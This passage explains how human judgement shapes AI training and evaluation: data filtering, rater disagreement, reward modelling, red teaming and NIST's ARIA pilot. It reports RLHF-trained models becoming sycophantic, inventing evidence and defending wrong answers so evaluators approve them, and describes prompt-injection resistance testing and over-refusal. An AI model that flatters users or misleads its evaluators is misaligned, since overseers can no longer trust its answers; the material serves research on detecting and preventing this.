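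The reply explains part of the gap, but it doesn't justify throwing out ordinary people's writing along with the caricatures. A developer also can't rely on one native speaker to decide which texts to keep, because the three raters barely agreed on which texts were appropriate for a model to produce (kappa 0.19) and agreed no better than chance on which were stereotyped (kappa −0.02).

Developers can at least measure how much of each group's writing a filter removes before they adopt it. They can also remove smaller pieces of text. *FLUX* cleaned individual lines instead of rejecting whole documents that contained a banned word. Along with other changes, this kept more text and produced a better model.

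### Removing dangerous text

Safety filters have a different purpose. Dangerous text can be accurate, well written and highly educational, so people have to decide what a model shouldn't know. The law already rules out some material, such as images of child abuse, but somebody may still have to confirm what a file contains.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a model. They used a language model to draw up a list of suspicious terms and passed any document with fewer than two of them, which cleared about 92% of the pre-training documents without further review. A classifier trained partly on documents labelled by experts could then judge the rest.

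In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total. They preferred losing some harmless biology text to letting dangerous text through. The model resisted attempts to teach it the missing knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But it could still use dangerous information included in a prompt, so filtering can't be the only safeguard.

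In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. This reduced the model's score above chance on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%. On a four-option test, where guessing gives 25%, a fall from 55% to 45% would be a reduction of that size. The model kept its useful abilities, but it also kept most of its harmful knowledge.

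### Judging a freshly pre-trained model

A base model is hard for people to rate because it continues text and hasn't yet learned to answer requests. If asked about back pain, it might write three more questions, as if completing a list. Raters would mostly mark down behaviour that fine-tuning will change, so developers usually wait until that stage to collect preference ratings.

During pre-training, they rely on loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text:

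loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

The best model that Mohri and colleagues trained on their small unfiltered sample had a loss of 3.37. Since e³·³⁷ is about 29, the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 29 equally likely tokens. Developers track loss on text they have kept out of training. If this loss jumps, or falls more slowly than they expected from smaller runs, they may pause the run, go back to an earlier saved copy and look for the cause.

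Loss can be misleading. Nait Saada and colleagues found that it sometimes got worse on trusted text while test scores improved. Developers therefore also test saved copies of the model during training. Oepen and colleagues did this after every billion tokens in runs of 100 billion. They looked for tests on which scores rose steadily with training, ended above chance, and ranked competing models consistently. A team using a test without these properties could stop a good run because of noise.

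Teams can also use small models to reject a dataset before paying for a large run. *DataComp-LM* compared ten ways of selecting data and found that results from smaller models correlated at 0.84 to 0.98 with those from a seven-billion-parameter model. The researchers later fine-tuned their finished seven-billion-parameter model to check that it could learn to follow instructions, which its base-model scores didn't measure.

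## What are raters asked when a model is fine-tuned, and what goes wrong?

Fine-tuning teaches a base model to answer requests. Raters write answers for the model to imitate, compare models' answers, and write or apply rubrics that turn a judgement into a score. Developers train the model on the results of all three, so it can pick up the raters' mistakes.

InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3, is an early and unusually well-documented example. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe hiring about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Applicants took a test of how well they spotted harmful outputs and how sensitive they were to different groups' preferences. The researchers trained those who did well, gave them detailed written instructions, and answered their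 questions in a shared chat room.

### Writing answers

A demonstration is an answer that a person writes to show the model what to do. InstructGPT's contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 requests. Many of the requests came from customers, but at first the contractors had to write requests themselves, because few customers were giving GPT-3 instructions yet. The model then learned to predict the contractors' answers token by token, much as it had learned to predict web pages.

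A demonstration shows one good answer but doesn't show which other answers would be worse. Writing one also takes skill, and Lambert points out in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The contractors also had to guess what an unknown customer wanted, and could skip a request only if it was very unclear. If they guessed wrong, the model learned to imitate the wrong answer.

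By 2026, developers were also collecting whole pieces of professional work. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* reports that OpenAI and Handshake AI, a data company, asked contractors for real documents, spreadsheets and code, each paired with the original request. Real work can show habits and standards that an invented exercise would miss, but it may contain an employer's secrets. OpenAI told contractors to remove confidential details first and pointed them to a ChatGPT-based tool to help.

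### Comparing answers

InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst for each of about 33,000 requests. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairs (9 × 8 / 2), and these comparisons overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted, meaning it fitted the examples it had seen at the expense of new ones. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a request together.

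The contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, a kappa of about 0.45. A second group, who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did, which is good evidence that the model had not just learned the quirks of the original 40 contractors. But both groups came from the same suppliers, and more than 96% of the requests were in English. Ouyang and colleagues say that the model reflects the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

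The method worked well by the contractors' own standards. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the equally large GPT-3 85% of the time. They also preferred models trained on both demonstrations and comparisons to models trained only on demonstrations.

Raters' choices depend on their instructions. InstructGPT's contractors put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when judging the finished models. Training could therefore reward a useful answer to a dangerous request, even though the same contractors would later mark that answer down.

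Collecting comparisons has since become a large and wasteful business. According to Lambert, developers want comparisons of answers from the current version of their own model, because different models write differently. A typical contract delivers weekly batches over about six weeks, and developers expect to throw out more of the early batches for poor quality. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of data probably never goes into a finished model.

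### How comparisons become a reward

Training needs a number for each answer, but raters have supplied only choices between answers. Developers usually bridge the gap with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that gives each answer a reward r and relates the difference between two rewards to the chance that a rater prefers one answer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Rearranging it gives the gap that a set of choices implies:

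rA − rB = ln(P / (1 − P))

If 73% of raters prefer A to B, the gap between their rewards is ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1.0. An even split gives a gap of 0, and a 90% preference gives about 2.2. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to both rewards changes nothing.

No one works out these gaps pair by pair, because most pairs get only one or two ratings. Developers instead train a reward model to assign a number to any answer, by minimising this loss over all the comparisons:

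loss = average of −ln(1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected))))

The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 1.0 above the other, 0.69 if it scores the two equally, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen answer 1.0 below the other. When 73 raters out of 100 choose A, the average loss is lowest if the model scores A about 1.0 above B. A larger gap would raise the total loss for the 27 raters who chose B by more than it would lower the total for the other 73.

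The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its earlier self. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this step (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback). In their version, the new probability of an answer is proportional to:

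old probability × exp(β × reward)

β measures how strongly the training favours high rewards. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers and start out equally likely. If A's reward is 1.0 higher than B's and β = 1, the model will give A 73% of the time, which matches the share of raters who preferred A. With β = 5, it will give A more than 99% of the time, even though 27% of raters preferred B.

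The training loss uses only which answer won, not the rater's reasons or whether both answers were bad. Some developers ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer, but Lambert notes that developers often keep only which answer won before training.

The reward also hides disagreement between groups. A 73% preference might come from raters who all find the choice close, or from two groups with firm and opposite views, and the reward is the same in both cases. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites research in which people's preferences diverged for systematic reasons on more than 30% of examples. To find such splits, a developer has to keep each rater's choices separate and look at them before fitting the reward.

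### Writing and applying rubrics

By 2025 and 2026, experts were doing much more of this work, and a lot of it involved rubrics. Josh Dzieza's feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, published in Chinese by 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), follows a former journalist working for Mercor, a company that sells training data. She joined several hundred people writing sample requests, ideal answers, and detailed lists of what made each answer ideal. Each task took hours and then went to a reviewer. The workers didn't know which company's model they were training. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals use its platform each week. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), the wider workforce includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

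Dzieza attributes the change to models' success at programming, where an automatic check can supply the reward. No such check exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. Models trained on general ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still unreliable, so developers paid experts to write criteria for good work.

A rubric becomes a reward when a person or a model checks each criterion and adds up the weights. For the imaginary tenants' assistant described earlier, an expert might write:

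| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the emergency number first | 5 | Yes |
| Mentions an appointment only if the booking system contains it | 3 | No |
| Doesn't ask for anything the tenant has already given | 1 | Yes |

This answer scores (5 + 1) / 9, or 0.67. Unlike a bare preference, the score shows what the answer got wrong. But the first criterion has no condition limiting when it applies, so training on it would teach the model to give the emergency number even to a tenant with a dripping tap. Criteria drift affects these rubrics too, so experts should read the model's answers during training and revise the rubrics.

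Developers don't need a rater for some requests. Lambert's example is a request for a poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A short program can check the letters, but not the quality of the poem. For mathematics, developers can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one and treat the correct one as the one a rater would have chosen.

Developers also use AI feedback, in which people write principles and a model applies them. For example, a developer can have a model answer in line with the principles and use its answers as the preferred half of each pair. The human judgement then comes from whoever writes the principles, and a badly worded one can affect every comparison. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examines public documents on six model families and describes a growing reliance on such methods. The documents all name helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness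 as aims, but they rarely state which takes priority when they conflict. They also give few details about how the companies chose and trained their raters. Models can now draft rubrics as well, as in *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), which generates them from several roles.

People still need to check AI feedback. Wu recounts that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of AI-rated answers, went unnoticed for months after the dataset's release, until someone inspected the data by hand. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

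### Inconsistent choices

Wu tested how well raters know their own choices. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. For four of the pairs, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected, presented it as their choice, and asked them to justify it. They noticed the switch 9% of the time. One participant had chosen an answer explaining how the planet Venus became linked with Lucifer. The participant then praised the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate.

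This suggests that asking raters for reasons won't reliably recover the information the loss discards, since people can sincerely explain a choice they never made. It doesn't prove that the original choices were bad. Nobody switches the answers in ordinary rating work, and 40% of the participants showed some sign of awareness. The participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which is more direct evidence of a problem.

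Wu then measured how much bad labelling matters by swapping the winner and loser in a share of the training pairs. Swapping 10% lowered the reward model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, so an ordinary check would probably miss it. The average reward gap was more sensitive, halving when about 16% of labels were wrong for a small reward model and 33% for a larger one. Errors on close pairs did far more damage than the same number of errors on easy pairs, and close pairs are where raters are most likely to make mistakes.

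A developer may also fail to notice the damage later. Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each request. When half the labels were swapped, which left pure noise, the chosen answers were no better than random ones, but the reward model's scores for them still rose as it had more answers to choose from. This is another reason to keep some evaluators and questions out of training.

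The obvious remedy is to have several people judge each pair. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), taking the majority choice of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If raters' errors were independent, the majority would have agreed about 81% of the time:

0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 ≈ 0.81

The smaller gain suggests that raters tend to misjudge the same pairs. Three ratings cost three times as much as one, so it makes sense to collect the extra ratings for close pairs. Leaving out the raters who agreed least with the researchers didn't help.

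Developers need to measure disagreement between raters in order to manage it. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a paper on testing AI for mental health, cites a review which found that most of the major papers it examined on training with human feedback gave no agreement figures in their methods. Experts disagree too, so replacing crowd workers with them doesn't solve the problem. The professionals who graded work for OpenAI's GDPval test agreed 71% of the time, almost the same rate as InstructGPT's contractors, although the professionals' tasks were much harder.

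### Longer and more agreeable answers

Majority voting can reduce random mistakes but not a preference that most raters share, such as the common one for longer answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier model trained on votes from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, that learned to write longer answers of lower quality. Careless rating can make this worse. As Wu swapped more labels, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 to 0.39. When the labels contain little information about quality, the reward model relies on something easy to measure, such as length.

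Excess length is one of the easier faults to correct because a developer can count words, compare answers of similar length, or subtract a penalty for padding. Lambert says length and formatting habits are easier to detect and reduce than sycophancy, the tendency to say what pleases the user instead of what is true or good for them.

Shapira and colleagues work out how sycophancy gets into the reward. Suppose a user believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The model could agree or correct the mistake. The reward model can learn which response is better only from raters' choices between an answer that agrees and one that corrects, not from comparisons of two agreeing answers or two corrections.

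If raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, the reward gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4. Under the idealised formula with β = 5, a model that initially agrees with the user half the time will end up agreeing about 88% of the time. Training can therefore turn a mild bias in the raters into a strong bias in the model.

Raters might prefer agreement because it seems kinder or because they share the user's mistake, but they don't always prefer it. Shapira and colleagues took a set of questions in which the user suggested something false, had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored the answers with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers earned the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the highest-scoring of several answers was chosen, sycophancy became more common on those questions as the number of answers grew,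 and less common on the rest.

This result counts against the argument in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) that no amount of preference data can solve the problem. The paper contends that asking "which response is better?" inevitably loses information, and that agreement with the user survives because it looks like quality. More data from the same biased raters certainly won't solve the problem. But if comparisons always favoured agreement, Shapira and colleagues shouldn't have found that the reward favoured the truth on most questions. Raters who recognise the error and know to penalise it can push training away from agreement.

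One possible remedy is to stop people from rating answers to their own requests. Someone who writes a request based on a false belief is likely to prefer an answer that repeats it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but haven't tested it. Lambert adds that separating the two roles is difficult in a long conversation, because the person writing the next message usually has to choose an answer before the conversation can continue.

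Shapira and colleagues also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the Sydney example, a penalty of 0.4 would cancel the gap and return the model to agreeing half the time, which is no worse than before but still poor. They cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy. Their own version, which changes the model as little as possible, is still only theoretical. It also needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult because an answer can endorse a mistake by leaving out the facts against it.

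Developers can tell raters to look for flattery. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it flattered users, and the company's contractors, some of whom read real users' chats, now check that answers aren't too sycophantic. Using an AI judge instead wouldn't necessarily help. When Wu pressed 13 models to abandon a preference they had just stated, the median model did so 91% of the time.

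### Persuasive wrong answers

Raters can also reward an answer because they can't see what is wrong with it. Wen and colleagues tested whether training on human feedback makes this more common. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which option was correct. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests.

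The researchers compared the same models before and after training with a reward. For the questions, they used one reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot had shown that people mostly wrote simple tests. Evaluators didn't know which version they were judging. Accuracy barely improved, but the evaluators approved more answers:

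| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before training | Wrong answers approved, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators tried at least as hard with the trained models. They used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's. The trained models were better at inventing evidence and at defending a wrong answer consistently. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote.

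*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts serious doubt on the cause, based on an inspection of the original code. During training, the code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the passage. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so sounding convincing was the main way left to score well.

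Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, a newer language model and the full passages, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, it learned to do little better than guess, so most of the improvement came from access to the full text. They didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators, retrain the programming model, or try the other reward for questions. They also found that the original code had cut short roughly a third of the programming problems.

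The evaluators in the original experiment were fooled into approving more wrong answers, but the re-examination shows that the experiment is a poor guide to how often normal training produces this effect. The experiment's result is most relevant where raters can't check an answer and reward whatever sounds right, which is close to the situation the faulty code created by accident.

The best remedy is to reward correctness directly where possible. When Wen and colleagues trained on the true answers, their models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often. Where people have to judge, they need enough time and the right material. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people couldn't read in three minutes. The students wrote only a few tests for each program, while the full test set averaged 34 per problem. Giving raters a wider range of tests could expose more faults.

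Developers can also have a model write a critique that lists possible errors for the rater to check. This is promising because checking a specific objection is often easier than finding an error unaided. But Wen and colleagues note that most research on this kind of help had not tested it on subtle, misleading mistakes. A critique could also contain a false objection to a correct answer, so a trial should measure how often raters reject correct answers as well as how often they catch wrong ones. Using experts should help too, but the experiment didn't compare evaluators of different ability.

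### Raters who use AI or sabotage the work

Some raters use AI to make the judgements they are paid to make themselves. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published by the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects. Two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work, and one admitted to having been dismissed for it. One contractor said there were "tons" of cases among thousands of workers. These personal accounts don't give a reliable rate. However, Mercor confirmed to Cox that it removes people when it establishes that they used AI. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, also reports that Mercor had caught contractors using AI to rate AI outputs.

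A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox about either choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. The contractor doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of other raters. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose honest raters prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time, so the reward gap is 1.0. If one rater in ten chooses at random, the overall preference for A falls to about 71% and the gap to 0.88. If one in ten always reverses an honest choice, the preference falls to 68% and the gap to 0.77. Raters still prefer A overall in both cases, so one such rater among hundreds probably does little harm.

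Raters' undisclosed use of AI could be harder to deal with than random choices, which partly cancel out. Raters who consult the same chatbot will share its preferences and errors, and their agreement with one another could make the data look better than it is.

Test items with known answers can catch careless or hostile raters. A developer might mix 20 clear comparisons into a rater's ordinary work and require at least 16 correct answers. Someone choosing at random would pass less than 1% of the time, while a rater who gets 90% of such items right would pass about 96% of the time. A chatbot would probably pass too. A saboteur who recognises the test items could answer only those honestly, so the test items need to look like the rest of the work.

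OpenAI's projects also employ contractors to review other contractors. According to the internal document that Cox obtained, these reviewers mustn't use AI detectors, because the detectors are unreliable. They look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work, and have to judge the overall pattern instead of relying on one clue. Mercor also requires time-tracking software. These checks are sensible, but they could flag honest contractors who use many dashes or experts who work fast. Under the document's rules, reviewers mustn't explain their suspicions, in case contractors learn to hide their AI use. This makes it harder for an honest contractor to answer an accusation. Cox gives no figures for how often reviewers are wrong.

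Better working conditions might prevent some of the problem. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists time pressure, unclear standards and inadequate training among their working conditions. In *I Work in Hollywood*, the screenwriter Ruth Fowler describes a project that promised 20 hours a week for two months but provided 10 hours a week for two weeks. Fowler went through seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026, according to an extract published by Longreads (2026). When raters change projects this quickly, they have little time to learn each project's instructions, and developers have little time to find out whose judgement to trust.

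## What do red teamers and safety raters decide before release?

A fine-tuned model may help almost all its users and still seriously harm a few people, so developers test it for harm before release. Red teamers test whether anyone can make the system fail. Safety raters decide whether its outputs break a written rule, and domain experts judge how serious a failure is.

The imaginary assistant for tenants shows why a developer needs all of these judgements. Suppose a red teamer gets it to tell a tenant that a smell of gas can wait until Monday. This proves that the failure is possible, but not how often ordinary tenants would get the same advice, because the red teamer was trying to cause it. A safety rater marks the answer as breaking the rule that the emergency number comes first, but would also mark an answer that gave the number in its second sentence. A gas engineer can tell the developer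 that the first mistake could kill someone, while the second would delay the tenant by a few seconds.

NIST (2025) defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how large its consequences would be. Red teaming alone measures neither. Raters have to judge a sample of ordinary conversations to estimate the likelihood, and a developer needs experts or, for some dangers, an uplift trial to estimate the consequences.

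Some raters assess the risk in a conversation before they assess the model's response. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), raters first decided whether each turn of a conversation contained a risk of self-harm or harm to others. If it did, they rated whether the model's response was proportionate to the risk and whether it damaged rapport with the user. With this order, a warm, fluent reply is less likely to distract raters from a sign of suicidal thoughts that the model missed.

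The rules also have to cover excessive caution, because an assistant that refused every request would pass a test that counted only dangerous answers. OpenAI, for example, checks how often its models refuse harmless requests as well as how often they answer harmful ones.

### How NIST tested seven applications

In NIST's pilot of the Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, red teamers, raters and ordinary users judged the same systems. Five organisations submitted seven chatbots, each for one or more of three tasks: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals to suit a person's diet, and planning a trip (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*).

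These tasks were harmless stand-ins for more serious risks. *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) used the television task to represent the problem of keeping dangerous information, such as details of biological materials, from users who shouldn't have it. Stand-ins spare testers from handling dangerous material, and NIST can reuse them. But an application that can withhold the ending of *Friends* might still reveal something dangerous, so NIST planned to check in each round how well its tasks represented the real risks.

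Each application went through three kinds of testing. In model testing, an engineer typically ran a fixed script of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules by releasing prohibited content or withholding permitted content. In field testing, ordinary users attempted a task, such as planning a meal around their own dietary needs, and then filled in a questionnaire.

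The red teamers also filled in a NIST questionnaire about how many attempts they had made, how many had worked, how much effort they had needed, and whether they had seen any harm outside the assigned task. Under the pilot plan, though, trained assessors would decide whether an attempt had succeeded. This is sensible because someone trying to break a system has a reason to count doubtful attempts as successes.

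*The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan in which NIST's annotators would study the rules and example answers, then have to pass a test before starting. They would also receive reference material, because they would need to know a plot, for example, to recognise a spoiler. NIST would tell them to judge only what appeared in the conversation, without guessing at the user's motives or attributing intentions to the application. It would not tell them which kind of testing each conversation came from, although an attack is often easy to recognise.

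Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations of 508 dialogues. Four of them made the 964 annotations in the category for broken rules. The other annotations covered matters such as the usefulness, relevance and style of the answers.

### What calibration did to the answers

NIST published two sets of answers to the question of whether an application had broken a rule, one before calibration and one after:

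| Answer | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 185 | 49 |
| No | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | None listed |

The remaining 223 annotations in this category have no answer to the question because the annotator answered "no" or "unable to determine" to the previous one.

Calibration means getting raters to apply a standard in the same way. In Schwartz and colleagues' published design, annotators would regularly discuss difficult cases and unclear instructions, and NIST would use their comments to refine the process. Conflicting answers would go to a formal review aimed at consensus. If that failed, NIST would record the differing answers separately instead of taking a majority vote. Amironesei's slides, *The Role of Annotation in ARIA*, also place a second level of review after calibration.

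If the pilot followed this design, the later figures mostly record decisions that annotators made together. "Yes" fell from 29% of the yes/no answers to 18%. The two columns probably count different things, so the drop may not mean that annotators were too strict at first and that discussion corrected them. The 964 initial annotations average nearly two per dialogue, but the 267 calibrated answers are too few to cover all 508 dialogues.

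This difference alone could change the percentage. If four annotators all flag one dialogue, and only one annotator reviews each of four others and clears it, half the answers are "yes" even though only one dialogue in five broke a rule. The calibrated answers may also come from an unusual selection of dialogues.

The initial answers are still worth keeping because the calibrated figures alone don't show how often the rule or the evidence was unclear. Annotators who reached the question chose "unable to determine" 15% of the time, despite their training and reference material.

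Discussion improves accuracy on some questions more than others. Raters can settle whether a recipe suits someone with a nut allergy once one of them notices that it contains almonds. But when they disagree about whether a remark is cruel, one may give in only because another is more senior or more stubborn. NIST's plan to keep unresolved answers separate is a good safeguard against this.

Other projects calibrate their raters before labeling starts. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety test for AI tutors, annotators study a safe, an unsafe and a borderline example for each of 11 categories of risk. They then label 15 or 30 practice items and discuss their disagreements. Only those who match at least 80% of the reference labels continue. This makes annotators consistent with whoever wrote the reference labels, so any mistake in those labels will carry over into their own.

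A team can also remove items that are hard to label. *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests how AI agents act when there are signs of risk, dropped four scenarios because the user's request was too ambiguous for annotators to reach a defensible label. The remaining scores are easier to interpret, but real users also make ambiguous requests, so a developer deciding on a release shouldn't exclude them all.

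### Why evaluators disagreed about a meal planner

NIST converted the pilot's answers into scores from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. One meal-planning application received very different scores depending on who judged it and how they had tested it:

| Who judged | What they judged | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Answers to the fixed prompts | 6.30 |
| Annotators | Red teamers' conversations | 3.74 |
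| Red teamers | Their own conversations | 3.05 |
| Annotators | Ordinary users' conversations | 3.56 |
| Ordinary users | Their own conversations | 2.03 |

The 6.30 is the annotators' average over five questions about the application's answers to the fixed prompts. The application did worst on basic functioning, at 9.00, and scored 5.33 for breaking rules. For ordinary users' conversations, the annotators answered the same five questions plus two about the content, and their average was 3.56. The users' own score of 2.03 comes from a questionnaire about whether the application was helpful, accurate, complete and satisfying, and whether it had given them information that conflicted with their diet. NIST used the median of those five scores instead of the average.

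The users' lower overall risk score may not mean that they missed problems the annotators noticed. Averaging the users' five scores raises their figure from 2.03 to 2.46, and counting only the five questions the annotators answered in both settings lowers theirs from 3.56 to 2.84, so the gap shrinks from about 1.5 points to 0.4. On the question most similar for both groups, whether the application had broken the user's requirements, the users' risk score was higher than the annotators' (3.33 against 2.50).

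One of the two extra questions, about superfluous information, raised the annotators' average a lot. The meal planner scored 7.42 on it, but the two other applications in the published example scored 7.41 and 7.42, so the question does little to distinguish the meal planner from them. Under the original design, annotators would also answer the content questions only for dialogues where they had already found a broken rule.

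The gap between the fixed prompts and ordinary use is harder to dismiss. On the same five questions, the annotators' scores averaged 6.30 for the fixed prompts and 2.84 for ordinary use. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) gives three possible reasons why the annotators' scores in model testing differed from the users' own: users missed problems, the application handles single automated prompts badly, or the prompts didn't represent real use. The first can't explain why the annotators also gave the users' conversations low scores.

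The demanding scripted prompts included a request for hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, followed by requests for versions to suit a vegetarian, someone with a nut allergy and someone with coeliac disease. Ordinary users described their own needs, and a person without allergies can't discover that an application ignores allergies. Having people type the scripted requests into a normal conversation would help show whether the requests or the automated delivery caused the high score. Until then, a developer should treat the failures as real, because the people most affected may be rare among the testers.

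Users were sometimes harsher than annotators. They gave one of the television applications a risk score of 5.00, while the annotators gave it 3.58. Users found it unhelpful and incomplete but reported almost no spoilers, while the annotators recorded a fair number of broken rules. Both groups could be right, because withholding permitted information counted as breaking a rule, and a user would experience that as an unhelpful answer.

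The meal planner's overall score was also 6.30, because NIST took the highest of the scores for model testing, red teaming and field testing. Taking the highest score prevents a good result in one kind of testing from hiding a bad one in another. It also lets a few unusual conversations determine the result, and Greenberg and colleagues note that the high scores for the fixed prompts came from small samples.

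The pilot was too small to show how often such applications fail in general. Greenberg and colleagues based their scores on 196 annotated sessions, with opinions from 51 red teamers and 19 ordinary users. Even if none of 19 randomly chosen users had received a dangerous recipe, the true rate could still have been as high as 15%, since 0.85¹⁹ is about 0.05. The users weren't a random sample of the public, and the organisations had volunteered their applications. The calibrated answers aren't broken down by kind of testing, so 49 out of 267 isn't a failure rate for ordinary use.

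NIST warns against comparing the scores of different applications, because each did a different task and the scores have no margins of error. Reva Schwartz of NIST told AFCEA, a US association for defence technology, that ARIA is a research programme and that NIST didn't design it for oversight or certification.

### How test results shape a release

Developers' own red teaming can be much more open-ended. For GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI asked red teamers to explore what the model could do, look for new risks, and test its unfinished safeguards. In one phase they used the model through a phone app, as ordinary users would. Red teamers with such a broad brief can find harms that nobody had thought of, but their results are difficult to count or compare. ARIA's red teamers had specific rules to break, which made their results easier to compare but focused their attention on harms that NIST had already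 imagined.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model in September, describes internal and external testing for ways around the model's safety training. When testers found one, OpenAI worked on a fix and kept the case to test later versions. Gray Swan, an outside company, also tested whether instructions hidden in other people's content could take control of the model.

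AI models now carry out many of the attacks in red teaming. OpenAI uses attacker models to generate prompts, and for one set of tests it took half the prompts from an attacker that hadn't contributed to GPT-6 Astra's training. Prompts from a new attacker are a better test than familiar attacks, but they don't replace people who may think of a different kind of harm.

A high success rate can be less reassuring than it looks, because attackers can keep trying. In OpenAI's internal tests, the rate at which its models resisted hidden instructions rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If every attempt were independent, the chance of resisting 100 in a row would be:

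0.9623¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2%, compared with 0.9979¹⁰⁰ ≈ 81%

This is a large improvement, but an attacker would still succeed at least once in about 19% of such series. The calculation is rough, since real attackers learn from their failures and some attacks are much stronger than others. In another set of tests, OpenAI gives an attacker several attempts and counts the model as successful only if it resists them all.

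OpenAI warns that its models' error rates on difficult conversations don't represent ordinary use, because it chose conversations that earlier models had handled badly. It also runs many of these tests without the filters that protect the finished product. The results help developers compare models and find weaknesses, but developers also need to test the complete system before deciding whether to release it.

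Developers can release a model or cancel it, but they can also retrain it, add safeguards, limit who has access, or delay. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the level in its safety framework at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company still released the model after strengthening its protections. The standard version refuses the more advanced cybersecurity tasks, and OpenAI initially limited access for such work to a group of testers.

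The framework also applied inside the company. OpenAI required the model to pass certain tests before staff could use it, restricted access at first, and paused work that didn't meet the new security rules. These safeguards matter because a dangerous model could do harm before customers have access to it.

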